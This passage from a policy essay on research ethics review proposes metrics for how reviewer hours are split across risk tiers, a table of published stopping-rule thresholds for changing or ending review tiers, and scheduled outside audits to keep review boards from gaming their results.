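The office should publish the share of reviewers' hours that goes to the top tier, since a fall in this share would be an early sign of ethics creep. In the earlier example, 30 dangerous projects took 4,500 hours and 300 simple checks took 1,500, so the top tier got 75% of the hours used. If the simple checks tripled to 900, they would take 4,500 of the 7,500 available hours. The 30 dangerous projects would then get 100 hours each instead of 150.

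Managers could improve the figure by moving ordinary projects into the top tier or by adding pointless forms to dangerous ones. The office should therefore also publish the number of projects in each tier and the hours per project.

#### A published stopping rule

A stopping rule states in advance which results would end or change the review. Without one, officials can explain away any disappointing result. The thresholds below are examples:

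| Result | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Expedited reviewers find no more hazards in test applications than the self-certification form does | The form replaces expedited review |
| Reviewers object to more than 20% of harmless tests | The office drops or rewrites the rule behind most of the objections |
| The top tier gets less than half of reviewers' hours | The office exempts the category that has produced the fewest real hazards |
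| Top-tier reviewers miss more than 20% of known hazards | A new team takes over, and dangerous work waits for it |

With 20 hazardous tests, a team that normally misses 10% would miss five or more about 4% of the time, so the last rule would rarely remove a good team by chance. A team that normally misses 30% would miss five or more about three-quarters of the time.

If expedited review adds no protection beyond what a form provides, researchers lose little by giving it up. But if top-tier reviewers miss too many hazards, abolishing their review would also let through the hazards they now catch.

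An outside auditor should calculate the results on fixed dates, so that the office cannot wait for a quarter with good results. To prevent a board from passing by setting itself easy tests, the auditor should also publish the test applications after the reviewers have finished with them, leaving out only sensitive details.
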